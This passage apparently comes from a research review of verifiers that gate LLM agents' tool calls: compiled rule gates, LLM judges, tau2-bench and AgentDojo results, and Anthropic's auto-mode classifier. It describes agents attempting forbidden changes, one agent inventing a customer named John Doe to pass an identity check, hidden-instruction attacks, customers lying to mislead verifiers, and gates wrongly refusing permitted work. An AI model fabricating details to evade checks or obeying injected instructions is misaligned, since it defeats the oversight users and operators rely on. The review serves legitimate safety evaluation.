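All four models over-claimed more on the agent's rules than on regulation, and GPT-4o went from the most cautious model to the least cautious. Rhodes attributes this to the agent's rules often naming database fields, which makes them look mechanical. One rule forbids the agent from setting `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. Code can easily read that field, but the evidence of consent is in the conversation.

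The last column is based on very little data, though. Only 24 of the credit agent's 73 rules count as needing judgment, and the company's rule set marks 20 of those as needing both code and judgment. If those 20 counted as decidable instead, only four judgment rules would remain, of which GPT-4o misrouted three and Opus misrouted one. The result is a reasonable warning about rules that name fields, but the percentages could be far off.

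The labels that define a correct answer on regulation also came from a language model, so Rhodes had one person sort 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing any model's output. Agreement between the models was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48, but the finding that models lean in opposite directions on regulation did not recur. All four leaned towards under-claiming, sending 45% to 85% of the decidable rules to a judge and only 3% to 18% of the judgment rules to code. Rhodes suggests that whole rules are less often decidable than the single conditions within them.

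Rhodes tried to reduce disagreement between the models with a longer prompt that included a decision procedure and eight worked examples. The share of AI Act conditions on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. But on the 71 regulatory conditions where they newly agreed, they were right only 58% of the time, while a program that always answered "decidable" would have scored 75%. Nearly all the errors were under-claims, so the longer prompt mostly made the models refer more conditions to a judge. When Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight others that were also correct, accuracy on the newly agreed conditions was 76%. The longer prompt did not reduce disagreement on the agent's rules.

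GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and newer models may do better. Rhodes added only one reasoning model, a small one with 14 billion parameters. It over-claimed on 92% of the agent's judgment conditions, more than any of the other four models, but its result is weak evidence about current frontier models.

This matters more for organizations with many rules. Rhodes argues that agents in finance or healthcare must obey thousands of rules written by outsiders, too many for people to sort. The airline's policy takes only a few minutes to read, so a person could sort its clauses once. The type of a condition doesn't change between actions, so a company could store the answer and have someone review it, rather than repeat the decision for every action as Rhodes describes.

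### COVER and the price of caution

Since no single model was reliable, Rhodes designed a procedure called COVER (short for "corroborate, then verify") that tests a proposed check instead of trusting a model's label:

1. Four models label the condition. If all of them call it decidable, it goes to the front of the queue.
2. A language model writes a check, which consists of a list of facts to read from the record of an action and a rule that combines them.
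3. The check has to pass four tests. It must do more than repeat a single fact. Its facts must come from fields that the agent cannot write. Changing a fact must be able to change the verdict. And the verdict must stay the same when code rewords the record without changing its meaning.
4. If the check passes, code enforces the condition from then on. Otherwise the condition goes to an LLM judge.

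The test on who can write a field matters because a check that read `customer_consent_logged`, which the agent can write, would rely on the agent's own claim that the customer had consented. Agent-C's confirmation tool has the same problem.

Rhodes compared COVER with the four models' unanimous vote on the credit agent's 73 rules, using 36 synthetic records:

| Method | Conditions given to code | Wrongly given to code | Precision | Share of decidable conditions given to code |
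|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous vote | 41 | 7 | 83% | 69% |
| COVER | 20 | 3 | 85% | 35% |

COVER made fewer errors mainly because it assigned fewer conditions to code. A random 20 of the panel's 41 conditions would contain between three and four errors on average. As the abstract reports, COVER rejected most of the conditions that the panel had wrongly admitted (five of seven), but it also halved the number of correctly admitted ones. Rhodes reports that COVER missed its target of beating the panel's precision while saving a similar number of judge calls.

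In an earlier version of the second stage, Rhodes had a model write a check for each condition and accepted the condition as decidable if the check agreed with an LLM judge on new cases. On the AI Act, this method accepted 43 of 173 conditions, and 79% of them were decidable. But for 16 of the 43, the judge had given the same verdict in every case, so agreeing with it was easy. Among the other 27, 67% were decidable, compared with 62% of all the conditions on which the judge's verdicts varied. Agreement with the judge therefore barely helped identify decidable conditions. It showed that code could reproduce the judge's answers, which it can do even when the judge applies a crude reading of a vague word.

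One check depended on a single fact, whether the agent had given advice about restructuring a debt. The code was exact, but a language model had to read the conversation to supply that fact, so the model was making the judgment. Rhodes repeated each reading five times and found that conditions needing judgment were about as stable as decidable ones. Consistency therefore didn't help tell the two apart, since a model can misread a conversation the same way every time.

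COVER also cannot detect when a check covers only part of a condition. One of the agent's obligations had three parts, and the generated check covered only one. Rhodes, the paper's only author, works for the company Confidential Core AI and wrote the synthetic records, so the procedure needs testing on other agents' rules.

### How a compiler's rules go wrong

Choosing the right clauses still leaves the job of writing the rules. *NOMOS*, from the company Corners, presents a compiler that does this in four passes, only one of which uses a language model:

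1. Code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause with a condition from a fixed list and names the tools to which the rule should apply. It does this five times.
3. Code checks each candidate rule against the definitions of the tools, then repairs it or rejects it. It also drops rules that appeared in only a minority of the five attempts.
4. Code writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from and a record of any repairs.

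The model can only choose from a list of 34 conditions for three domains. People wrote the list and the code that evaluates each condition, and recorded which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments it needs. For example, given the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the model has to choose the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` and attach it to the tool that changes flights. This is much easier than writing a program from scratch, and the error rates are for this easier task.

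A rule can be a prohibition or a precondition. A prohibition blocks a call while its condition is true, so the call goes through if nobody has recorded the relevant fact. A precondition blocks the call until its condition is true, so a missing fact stops the call. The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization. In an earlier version, the language model chose the form and sometimes picked the wrong one, writing rules that blocked the permitted case. Now the model can only complete the phrase "block when", and code determines the form.

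Even with these restrictions, many candidates were defective. The counts come from the airline and retail policies of *τ²-Bench*.

| Defect | Example | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Nobody may use any tool before logging in, including the login lookup | 0 | 4 |
| A confirmation rule covers tools that only read | The customer must approve a check of a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
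| The condition needs an argument the tool doesn't have | A cancellation rule about insurance applies to flight changes | 8 | 1 |
| No tool could ever satisfy the condition | Login is required at an airline whose agent has no login tool | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool, and code cannot narrow it down | A rule about compensation applies to all tools | 11 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **29 (36.7%)** | **7 (13.2%)** |

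A sensible reading of a policy can produce an unusable rule, as happened with the login rule. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in. But the agent authenticates a customer by looking up an email address or a name and postcode, and the rule blocked those lookups too, so no customer could log in. The compiler fixed this by exempting the two lookup tools.

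The percentages are based on candidates rather than clauses, and the model processed each policy five times, so one misunderstanding could appear as up to five defects. The four blocked logins, for example, may well be one mistake repeated in four of the five attempts. After merging duplicates and dropping minority candidates, the compiler kept ten airline rules and five retail rules.

In a separate experiment that better shows the value of the checks, the researchers ran the third pass on a fresh set of candidates with and without its checks. With all the checks, it produced eight airline rules and four retail rules, all of which could function. Without any checks, it produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could not function, and five retail rules, three of which could not function, including one that would have blocked every retail login.

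Here, a rule "could not function" if it blocked its own remedy, set a condition nobody could satisfy, or was missing an argument. The compiler checks for exactly these defects, so the perfect score with the checks switched on shows only that they work as intended. The figures without the checks are more informative because they show how often a language model writes defective rules even when it must choose from a fixed list.

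A rule that never blocks anything is more dangerous than one that blocks every login, which a developer would quickly notice because the agent could do nothing. The researchers also adapted their compiler to AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. There, a prohibition allows a call if the argument it inspects doesn't exist. The model attached a rule about unknown recipients to several tools that have no argument named `recipient`, including one whose argument is called `recipients`. Those rules looked correct but blocked no calls in any run, and the researchers had to add another check to find them.

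Such checks were still needed with a stronger language model. When the researchers compiled the airline policy with a frontier model, six of its 91 candidates used an argument that the tool did not have. The model also produced a login rule that would have refused every call to all 14 airline tools, because the airline's agent has no way to log anyone in.

The checks are run on one rule at a time, so they can miss a conflict between two rules. If two rules each block the tool needed to satisfy the other, both pass the checks and the agent gets stuck. The researchers built such a pair, and their software loaded it without reporting a problem.

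### Replaying rules on past runs

A rule can be well formed and still require the opposite of what the policy intends. A telecom company's policy required agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule that forbids sending the request while the bill is overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check because the tool existed, it had the right arguments, and the condition could be satisfied.

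The researchers caught the error by replaying the rules over transcripts of runs in which the agent had worked without a gate and which the benchmark had scored as successful. For each combination of a rule and a tool, they counted how many of the agent's calls the rule would have refused. The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49 calls (95.9%), while the same condition would have refused none of the 44 calls to the tool that restores a suspended phone line. Deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful protection, so the software reports the faulty combination instead.

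This test needs no new runs or language-model calls, but the only evidence for it is one bad rule found during development. The researchers flag any combination that refuses at least 90% of calls, and they cite the same rule to explain that threshold. The test flagged nothing in the airline or retail rules, where the highest refusal rate was five of six calls, for the rule that requires confirmation before booking a flight. Most such refusals occurred because the gate requires a separate "yes" for each change, while the agent had made several changes after one "yes".

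A correct rule can have a high refusal rate if the agent often breaks it, because the benchmark may score a run as successful even if the agent, for example, skipped a confirmation. A rule that is wrong only in uncommon cases will have a low refusal rate.

The replay test does not isolate mistakes like the one in the basic-economy rule. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket but allows an upgrade to another cabin. Both changes go through the same tool. The compiled rule blocks that tool for every basic-economy ticket, so it also blocks permitted upgrades. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review the gate's refusals, compared its answers with the transcripts, and found at least four false refusals of this kind.

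They had also written a set of airline rules by hand, and it contained the same mistake, which weakens the comparison with the compiled rules. On recorded airline calls, the hand-written rules refused all 228 calls that the compiled rules refused, which would suggest that the compiled rules had a precision of 100%. Some of those refusals were wrong under the policy, but the comparison could not reveal this because both sets shared the mistake.

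In the opposite comparison, the compiled rules refused 97.4% of the calls that the hand-written rules refused for the airline, and 80.5% for the retailer. The retail compiler produced no rule about where a refund may go or about exchanging an item for the same item. It also left the tool that changes a customer's address out of its confirmation rule. Checking the rules themselves cannot reveal a policy clause that never became a rule. The compiled rules still greatly reduced violations when the researchers attached them to running agents.

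### When the model writes the code

In other systems, a language model writes the check. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, an IBM compiler that produces Python code for each tool. A language model first links passages of the policy to the tools they govern. For each passage, it writes examples of requests that do and don't comply. The system turns these examples into tests, and a model writes guard code and revises it until the code passes the tests or no attempts remain.

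Passing those tests doesn't show that the guard is right, because a model wrote both the tests and the code, and the same misreading of a clause can appear in both. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore wrote 61 tests by hand for the six airline tools that change data. The best code, from GPT-4.1, passed an average of 82% of the tests per tool when people had linked the policy to the tools, and 75% when a model had. Results for individual tools ranged from 54% to 100%. Code from GPT-4o averaged only 31%.

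Even 82% is less impressive than it looks, because 36 of the 61 tests describe violations, and a guard that refused every request would therefore pass 59% of the tests. The guards failed more often on permitted requests, largely because faulty code crashed regardless of the request. A guard that crashes on every call would probably pass the violation tests without detecting any violation.

Linking the policy to the tools also caused errors. GPT-4o found 77% of the passages that the researchers had linked by hand, and 88% of its links were correct. The researchers consider missed passages more serious than wrong links, because an expert can delete a wrong link more easily than notice a missing one. When they added unrelated retail policies after the airline's policy, the F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.65. It only partly recovered, to 0.71, when the airline's policy came last. Real companies'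 policies are often long and full of irrelevant material, so the score on them would probably be lower than 0.80.

Later papers disagree about whether these guards can read the conversation. *PolicyGuard* reports that they cannot, and therefore cannot check whether a customer confirmed. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that they can use the conversation history. The two reports may be based on different versions of the software. The difference matters because Zwerdling and colleagues' compiler links the confirmation clause to the cancellation tool, and if the guard for that tool sees only the database, it cannot check the clause.

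Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write both the rules and the predicates for AgentSpec. They gave it a description of each agent and three example rules. For two of the agents, they also gave it a tenth of the risky scenarios and tested its rules on the rest. The rules stopped 87% of the risky code. In the driving tests, they prevented five of eight traffic violations, while hand-written rules prevented all eight.

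For household robots, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but the two labels are probably swapped. They also describe 95.56% as the share of risky tasks that the rules stopped, which is recall. The test used 225 risky tasks, and stopping 215 of them gives a recall of 95.56%. No whole number of tasks out of 225 gives 70.96%, but 215 out of 303 does. That would be the precision if the rules had stopped 215 risky tasks and 88 safe ones.

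The two readings describe very different checkers. If the published names are correct, o1's rules missed 29% of the risky tasks, and about 4% of their blocks were false alarms. If the names were swapped, the rules missed 4% of the risky tasks, and 29% of their blocks were false alarms.

The errors that Wang and colleagues describe include blocking safe actions and missing unsafe ones. A guideline about avoiding unsafe pouring became a ban on pouring anything, so the robot could not water a plant. A rule about lit candles never checked whether the robot was holding one. A rule against heating unsuitable objects overlooked a kettle full of wine. In the code tests, the model sometimes protected only the system files named in its examples and ignored similar files in the same folder. An LLM judge could have made the same mistakes, but these are in the code of the checks.

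### Errors fixed in advance

A checker that runs without a language model can still enforce a model's misreading of a policy if the model wrote the rules. A wrong rule causes the same mistake on every action it covers until someone corrects it. An LLM judge may misread a clause in only some conversations, which limits the damage from a single misreading but makes it harder to find.

The practical advantage of compiled rules is that people can check them for errors before the agent starts work. *NOMOS* prints its ten airline rules next to the sentences they came from, and a careful reader could compare them in a few minutes. Reviewing a judge would mean testing it on many conversations, and it might still behave differently in the next one. But inspection catches a misreading only if the reviewer doesn't share it, and the basic-economy rule shows that people can make the same mistake as the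 compiler. A reviewer should also start from the policy and look for a rule matching each sentence, because reading the rules alone won't reveal a missing one. For *NOMOS*, this would have shown that two of the eight airline sections and four of the twelve retail sections produced no candidate rules, although some of those sections may contain nothing for a gate to enforce.

Stored rules also have to be updated when the policy changes. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a component for building agents. The component, which is based on ToolGuard, generates guard code from a written policy and can reuse that code in later runs. If an airline extended its free cancellation period from 24 to 48 hours, an LLM judge that received the new text could apply it to the next call. Reused guard code would keep refusing cancellations after 24 hours until someone regenerated it, and the new code would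 need the same review as the old.

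## Experiments with a verifier attached to a working agent

Whether a verifier helps a running agent often depends on what the agent does after a refusal. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that tried to change a booking before checking the customer's identity. After the verifier rejected the call, the agent asked for the customer's details and then completed the task properly.

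*NOMOS* describes an agent whose first attempt at a booking, which the customer had agreed to, failed because of a formatting error. The gate blocked the second attempt because it accepts only one attempt per "yes". The agent could have asked the customer again, but it transferred them to a human. In another run, a gate stopped an agent from deleting file 11, which the user had asked it to delete, and the agent deleted file 1 instead.

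A verifier's error rates alone don't determine how many tasks the agent completes, because the agent may get stuck even when the verifier is right to block an action. Results also depend on the agent's model, since some models recover from a blocked action much better than others.

### How τ²-bench scores an agent

Most of these experiments use τ²-bench, the source of the airline policy in the earlier examples. It grades each conversation with a simulated customer as a pass or a fail by comparing the final database with the one a correct agent would have left. In some tasks it also checks what the agent said. The benchmark has 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks.

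Agents often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so researchers run each task several times and report pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k trials. If it succeeded in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

*C(c, k) / C(n, k)*

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from c. An agent that passes four trials out of five scores 80% on pass^1, 60% on pass^2 (6 of the 10 possible pairs) and 0% on pass^5. The published figure is the average over all tasks. With five trials per task, pass^5 is simply the share of tasks that the agent never failed.

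This scoring can favor verifiers that block too much. According to *PolicyGuard*, the agent should refuse the customer's request in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. An agent that never changed a record could therefore pass as many as 48% of the airline tasks.

### Hand-written gates on the airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues attached four hand-written gates to an airline agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Without the gates, 78% of the agent's failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message. With them, the agent succeeded in 105 of 250 runs (42.0%), up from 74 (29.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 4 to 21 percentage points. Pass^5, the share of tasks the agent completes in all five attempts, rose from 8% to 26%.

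In a replication with 15 more runs of each task under each condition, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, a gain of 12.3 points, so the first result was not just a lucky set of runs. But the replication used the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show whether the gates would work as well on new ones.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The gates were especially useful on a task in which the customer lies about the circumstances of a booking. The cancellation gate checked the booking record, not the customer's story. Agents running GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 passed this task in all 16 runs with the gates, and in at most one run in 16 without them.

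In the audit of refusals, the cancellation gate's precision was 100% and the baggage gate's was 5%. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement. Yet when they removed it from a set of five gates, success fell by only two points, and removing any of the others raised success by three to six points. Changes this small may be random, but they give no reason to think that the other gates helped.

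With GPT-5.2 as the agent, the same four gates raised the success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody has replicated the result. The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of the 250 runs, so the stronger model also attempted forbidden changes. On three tasks where the gates blocked calls, the agent did worse than it did without them.

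Two further tests covered settings where gates should add little. The retail tools in τ²-bench already reject many forbidden calls. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, mostly because a bug in one gate blocked corrected retries that the tool would have accepted. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where the gate never blocked anything, success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it. Gates seem worth adding mainly when a tool would otherwise carry out forbidden calls.

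None of these tests included an LLM verifier. Reddy and colleagues also didn't test a prompt that restated the rules the gates enforced, or a step in which the agent reviewed its own action. Each refusal told the agent what was wrong, so some of the gain may have come from that information rather than from the block. Their results are evidence that gates are better than no verifier, but not that they are better than these alternatives.

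The choice of tasks also strongly affects the size of the gain. On eight tasks selected because agents often broke the rules in them, the gain in the same runs was 30 points instead of 12. FORGE, formerly called PCAS, checks actions against policies written in the logic language Datalog. *NOMOS* reports that FORGE raised success from 52 to 88 of 90 runs, or from 58% to 98%, but on only six selected airline and retail tasks. *NOMOS* does not name the agent model used. Because the tasks were selected, this 40-point gain is weak evidence of the gain on all 164 tasks.

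### A verifier that reads the conversation

*PolicyGuard* presents an LLM judge of the same name, which reviews each tool call that would change a record. The judge receives the written policy, the full conversation and a tool-specific checklist that another model drafted from the policy. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent one to three sentences explaining what is missing. In the main tests, the judge used the same model as the agent but ran in a separate model call.

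The researchers compared it with ToolGuard, the IBM compiler that produces Python guards. The table shows how many airline tasks each agent passed in all four trials.

| Agent | Verifier | All tasks (50) | Tasks that call for a refusal (24) | Tasks that call for a change (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| | ToolGuard | 26 | 21 | 5 |
| | PolicyGuard | 29 | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 36 | 23 | 13 |
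| | ToolGuard | 29 | 24 | 5 |
| | PolicyGuard | 39 | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| | ToolGuard | 22 | 19 | 3 |
| | PolicyGuard | 30 | 24 | 6 |

PolicyGuard added 15 passes across the three agents, 13 of them on tasks where the agent should refuse, and it did not make the agents worse at permitted changes. ToolGuard also improved refusals, but it prevented Claude from completing many legitimate requests. PolicyGuard's gain is statistically significant when the three agents' results are combined, although several of the results for individual agents could be due to chance.

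An agent can pass more tasks in total while becoming much less useful. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, ToolGuard raised the number of tasks passed from 10 to 16, but the agent passed none of the 26 tasks that required a change. With PolicyGuard, it passed 18 tasks, including two of those 26.

The evidence outside the airline tasks is weak. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, the agent passed one more task with PolicyGuard than without a verifier on each of the full retail and telecom sets. *PolicyGuard* presents these results as improvements, but a difference of one task in 114 could easily be due to chance.

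The experiments also included a small, direct test of self-verification. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own pending change with the same policy and checklist, it passed 25 airline tasks, compared with 23 without a check and 29 with the separate verifier. This fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that models judge an action more leniently when it appears as their own, although the two kinds of check differed by only four tasks.

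To test whether the conversation mattered, the researchers removed the customer's and agent's messages from the input to a version of the verifier that had no checklist. The agent's success rate on tasks that required a change fell from 26% to zero in 104 runs. Without the messages, the verifier could not check whether the customer had agreed to anything. The agent did slightly better than before on tasks that called for a refusal.

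A gate could still handle more of the policy than *PolicyGuard* suggests. The paper classifies 29 of the airline's 43 requirements as impossible to check from a call's arguments alone. By its labels, 10 of those 29 need only a database lookup, which Reddy and colleagues' gates can perform. The other 19 depend on the conversation.

Reading the conversation also exposes the verifier to lies. When a customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, the agent with PolicyGuard reliably handled 21 of the 24 refusal tasks, compared with all 24 when there was no such claim. Without a verifier, the agent reliably handled 18 with or without the claim.

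This comparison was also run by the developers of one of the systems. PolicyGuard returns instructions for the agent's next step, while ToolGuard returns a fixed error message, so some of PolicyGuard's advantage may come from better explanations rather than better verdicts.

### A compiled gate against an LLM verifier

*NOMOS* compares its own gate, which enforces the ten compiled airline rules, with an LLM verifier that its researchers built in the style of PolicyGuard. Gemma 4 26B, an open model, played both the agent and the customer. Each condition had 250 runs.

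| Verifier | pass^1 | pass^5 | Mean time per run | Verifier's model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 20.0% | 20.1 s | 0 |
| Compiled gate | 47.6% | 32.0% | 21.3 s | 0 |
| LLM verifier | 47.2% | 38.0% | 37.1 s | 347 |

Runs with the LLM verifier were 74% longer than runs with the gate. Neither difference in task success is statistically significant, but that doesn't show the two verifiers are equally good. On pass^5, the agent passed 19 tasks with the LLM verifier and 16 with the gate. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 percentage points in the gate's favor to 18 in the LLM verifier's favor, so a real 10-point advantage for the LLM verifier would fit the data well. To show that the two are practically equal, researchers would have to set in advance the largest difference that doesn't matter, then run enough tasks to rule out anything larger.

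When the verifier used a model on the researchers' own hardware, pass^5 fell to 16%, significantly below the gate's score and below the 20% the agent achieved with no verifier. *PolicyGuard* reported a smaller loss from replacing GPT-5.4 with the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini as the verifier. The number of tasks passed in all four trials fell from 29 to 26, still above the 23 without a verifier.

Since the gate's developers also built the rival, they may have tuned it less carefully than its original developers would have. The LLM verifier allowed 174 changes, and 116 went through with the gate. *NOMOS* doesn't report how many of the 174 broke the policy, so the test can't show which verifier missed more violations.

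### Fewer violations and fewer changes

*NOMOS* reports violations with and without its gate. The researchers wrote separate reference rules covering 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses, and applied them to every call to a tool that can change a record. The last column shows the total minus the violations.

| Domain | Verifier | Changes | Violations | Violation rate | Changes without a violation |
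|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | None | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 119 |
| Airline | Gate | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 113 |
| Retail | None | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 423 |
| Retail | Gate | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 542 |

A verifier can reduce violations simply by stopping the agent from acting, so compliant changes need to be counted too. Airline changes fell from 353 to 116 with the verifier, but the number that complied with these rules hardly fell, and in retail that number rose.

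The airline result depends on how the policy is read. The reference rules require a new "yes" for every change, and 66.3% of the changes made without the gate violated the policy on that reading. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the rate falls to 36.8%. About 223 of the 353 changes made without the gate are then compliant, compared with 113 under the gate, so the gate cut compliant changes by about half as well as removing almost all violations.

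With the gate, safe completion, the share of runs in which the agent passes the task without breaking any of the clauses the researchers check, rose from 32.4% to 47.6% in the airline domain. In retail, ordinary success fell slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%, but safe completion rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, because 52 of the 239 successful runs without the gate included a violation. Nearly all of the retail gain disappears on the lenient reading, which puts safe completion without the gate at 47.1%, but the airline gain remains significant.

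Even safe completion can reward inaction, because an agent that correctly refuses a request also completes the task safely. With Llama 3.3 70B as the airline agent, the gate raised success from 22.8% to 46.8%, and none of the successful runs contained a violation. But the agent made only 28 changes to records in 250 runs, down from 413, and its success rate is just below the 48% that an agent might achieve by never changing a record. *NOMOS* describes this as the gate correcting a model that often breaks the rules, but it could equally be that the agent now succeeds almost only when it should refuse. Separate results for tasks that require a change and tasks that require a refusal, like those in *PolicyGuard*, would show which explanation is right.

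### Wrong refusals

The reference rules contain the same error about cabin upgrades on basic-economy tickets as the compiled rules, so comparing the two could not reveal when the compiled rules wrongly refused an upgrade. Of the unguarded agent's 234 violations under the reference rules, 10 were permitted upgrade attempts. Excluding them lowers the violation rate only from 66.3% to 63.5%, but refusing a customer a permitted upgrade is still wrong.

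Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed the 109 refusals from the replay of successful runs and would have allowed 57 of the calls. In 48 of those 57 cases, Claude and the gate disagreed about whether one "yes" can cover several changes. In the other nine, the records supported the gate six times and Claude three times, and all three were cases of the basic-economy error.

Claude was not a reliable reference either. In a separate check of 159 changes, it disagreed with the reference rules 77 times. According to the transcripts, Claude was wrong in 30 of these cases and the rules were wrong in three. For example, Claude rejected cancellations of bookings made 23 hours earlier, although the policy allows 24 hours. Almost all the other disagreements were about how to interpret the confirmation clause. The researchers had deliberately included many violations in the sample, so Claude's error rate would probably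 differ in ordinary use. Still, its mistakes illustrate how a model can misjudge clauses that code can check exactly.

### When legitimate work resembles an attack

Wrong refusals did much more harm on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks. The researchers wrote a one-page security policy for each of the benchmark's four domains and compiled it into three or four rules. The main rule, with some exceptions, allows an agent to send money, messages or files only to destinations the user has named. The table gives the results for Gemma 4 26B.

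| Domain | Successful attacks, no gate | Successful attacks, gate | Legitimate tasks completed, no gate | Legitimate tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The gate stopped almost every attack, but in Slack it also stopped most of the work. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarize an article that a colleague has posted. The agent then has to open a link it found in a message, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. The rule blocks both because the user named neither link. Bank customers more often name the person they want to pay, or have paid them before, so the rule blocks less of their work. The losses in travel and banking are small enough to be due to chance.

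A weaker set of compiled Slack rules let the agent complete 57.1% of legitimate tasks but allowed 14.3% of attacks to succeed. An LLM verifier might balance the two better, since it could check whether opening a particular link serves the user's request, but the attacker's message might also mislead it. *NOMOS* doesn't test an LLM verifier on AgentDojo.

A count of zero successful attacks can leave out some harm. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, the agent made a payment the attacker had asked for but sent it to someone in the user's payment history. The policy permits payments to such people, and AgentDojo didn't count these runs as successful attacks because the attacker's goal wasn't met.

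AgentDojo's scoring can also overcount successful attacks. With Llama 3.3 70B as the Slack agent, it recorded 11 successful attacks even though the gate had blocked every malicious call in them. AgentDojo scored these attacks by the calls the agent attempted, including those that never ran.

### Enforcement over longer conversations

Sah and colleagues report much less benefit from verification. They tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the original τ-bench. In the guarded version, the same model plans each step, proposes an action and then checks it against explicit safety rules. The agent gets up to three attempts per turn, and the system accepts the third even if the verifier rejects it.

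A separate program then looked for violations such as skipping an identity check, acting without confirmation or inventing a customer's details. The table compares the guarded agents with agents that have neither a planner nor a verifier.

| Agent and domain | Completed, unguarded | Completed without a violation, unguarded | Completed, guarded | Completed without a violation, guarded | Text processed, relative to unguarded |
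|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0% | 23.3% | 0% | 2.8× |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 2.2× |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0× |

The "verifier tax" in the title is this extra computation. Some of it comes from the added planning step, so verification alone requires less computation than the tax suggests.

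Sah and colleagues conclude that the verifier recognizes violations well but the agent can't recover from a block. They report that with GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94% of forbidden proposals. Yet almost every retail task that this agent completed contained a violation. The rule that accepts a third attempt explains few of these violations, because it took effect in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier, so the verifier must have approved most of them itself. In one unguarded run, the agent got past an identity check by inventing a customer called John Doe, which a verifier that reads only text may not notice. The paper recommends using code to check whether each identifier came from the customer or an earlier tool result.

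The low success rates after a block partly reflect how often these agents failed anyway. Success after a block ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the setting and the kind of rejection, though some of these figures rest on only a few runs. Most were below 27%. Across all runs with a verifier, agents succeeded in 18.7% of those with a block but no tool error, compared with 21.3% of those with neither. Success fell to 7.7% in runs with both, so blocks may do more damage when the agent is already struggling with its tools.

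Verification slowed the agents down early in a conversation. After five turns, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0% of airline tasks without verification and 9.3% with it, but the final success rates were about the same. In a separate retail test, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased success from 3.2% to 5.2%, and limits of up to 80 turns brought no further gain. The same model had completed about 21% of retail tasks in the main experiment. Sah and colleagues attribute this gap to randomness in the simulated customer, but it seems too large for that, so the turn-limit test is weak evidence. The test also varied the number of turns allowed rather than the number of steps the task needed.

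Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the verifier-tax finding as very low because nobody has independently replicated it. They attribute the tax to agents looking for another way around the check, but in Sah and colleagues' own experiments, agents usually repeated themselves or stalled after a block. By contrast, GPT-5.2 passed 60 of 90 runs with Reddy and colleagues' gates, up from 30 without them, on the tasks where the gates blocked calls. The tests differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the model, but results from small agents are a poor guide to how stronger agents will respond to being blocked.

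## Error rates reported from deployed coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on the LLM judges that approve their coding agents' actions in real use. Each company combines its judge with fixed rules and chose what to measure. Their percentages often have different denominators, so they are less comparable than they look.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview in March. It became the default for new sessions on the company's individual and team plans in August. Auto mode's fixed rules approve file reads, searches and edits inside the project directory, and users can add their own approval rules. The LLM judge, which Anthropic calls the classifier, evaluates all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March.

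Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands, and many of those rules approved any command starting with `python`. Since a Python command can run any program, such a rule would otherwise let some of the most dangerous actions skip the classifier.

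The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under an instruction to lean toward blocking. If the verdict is "allow", the action runs. Otherwise the classifier reads the same input again, reasons step by step and gives a final verdict. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a few need the slower reasoning.

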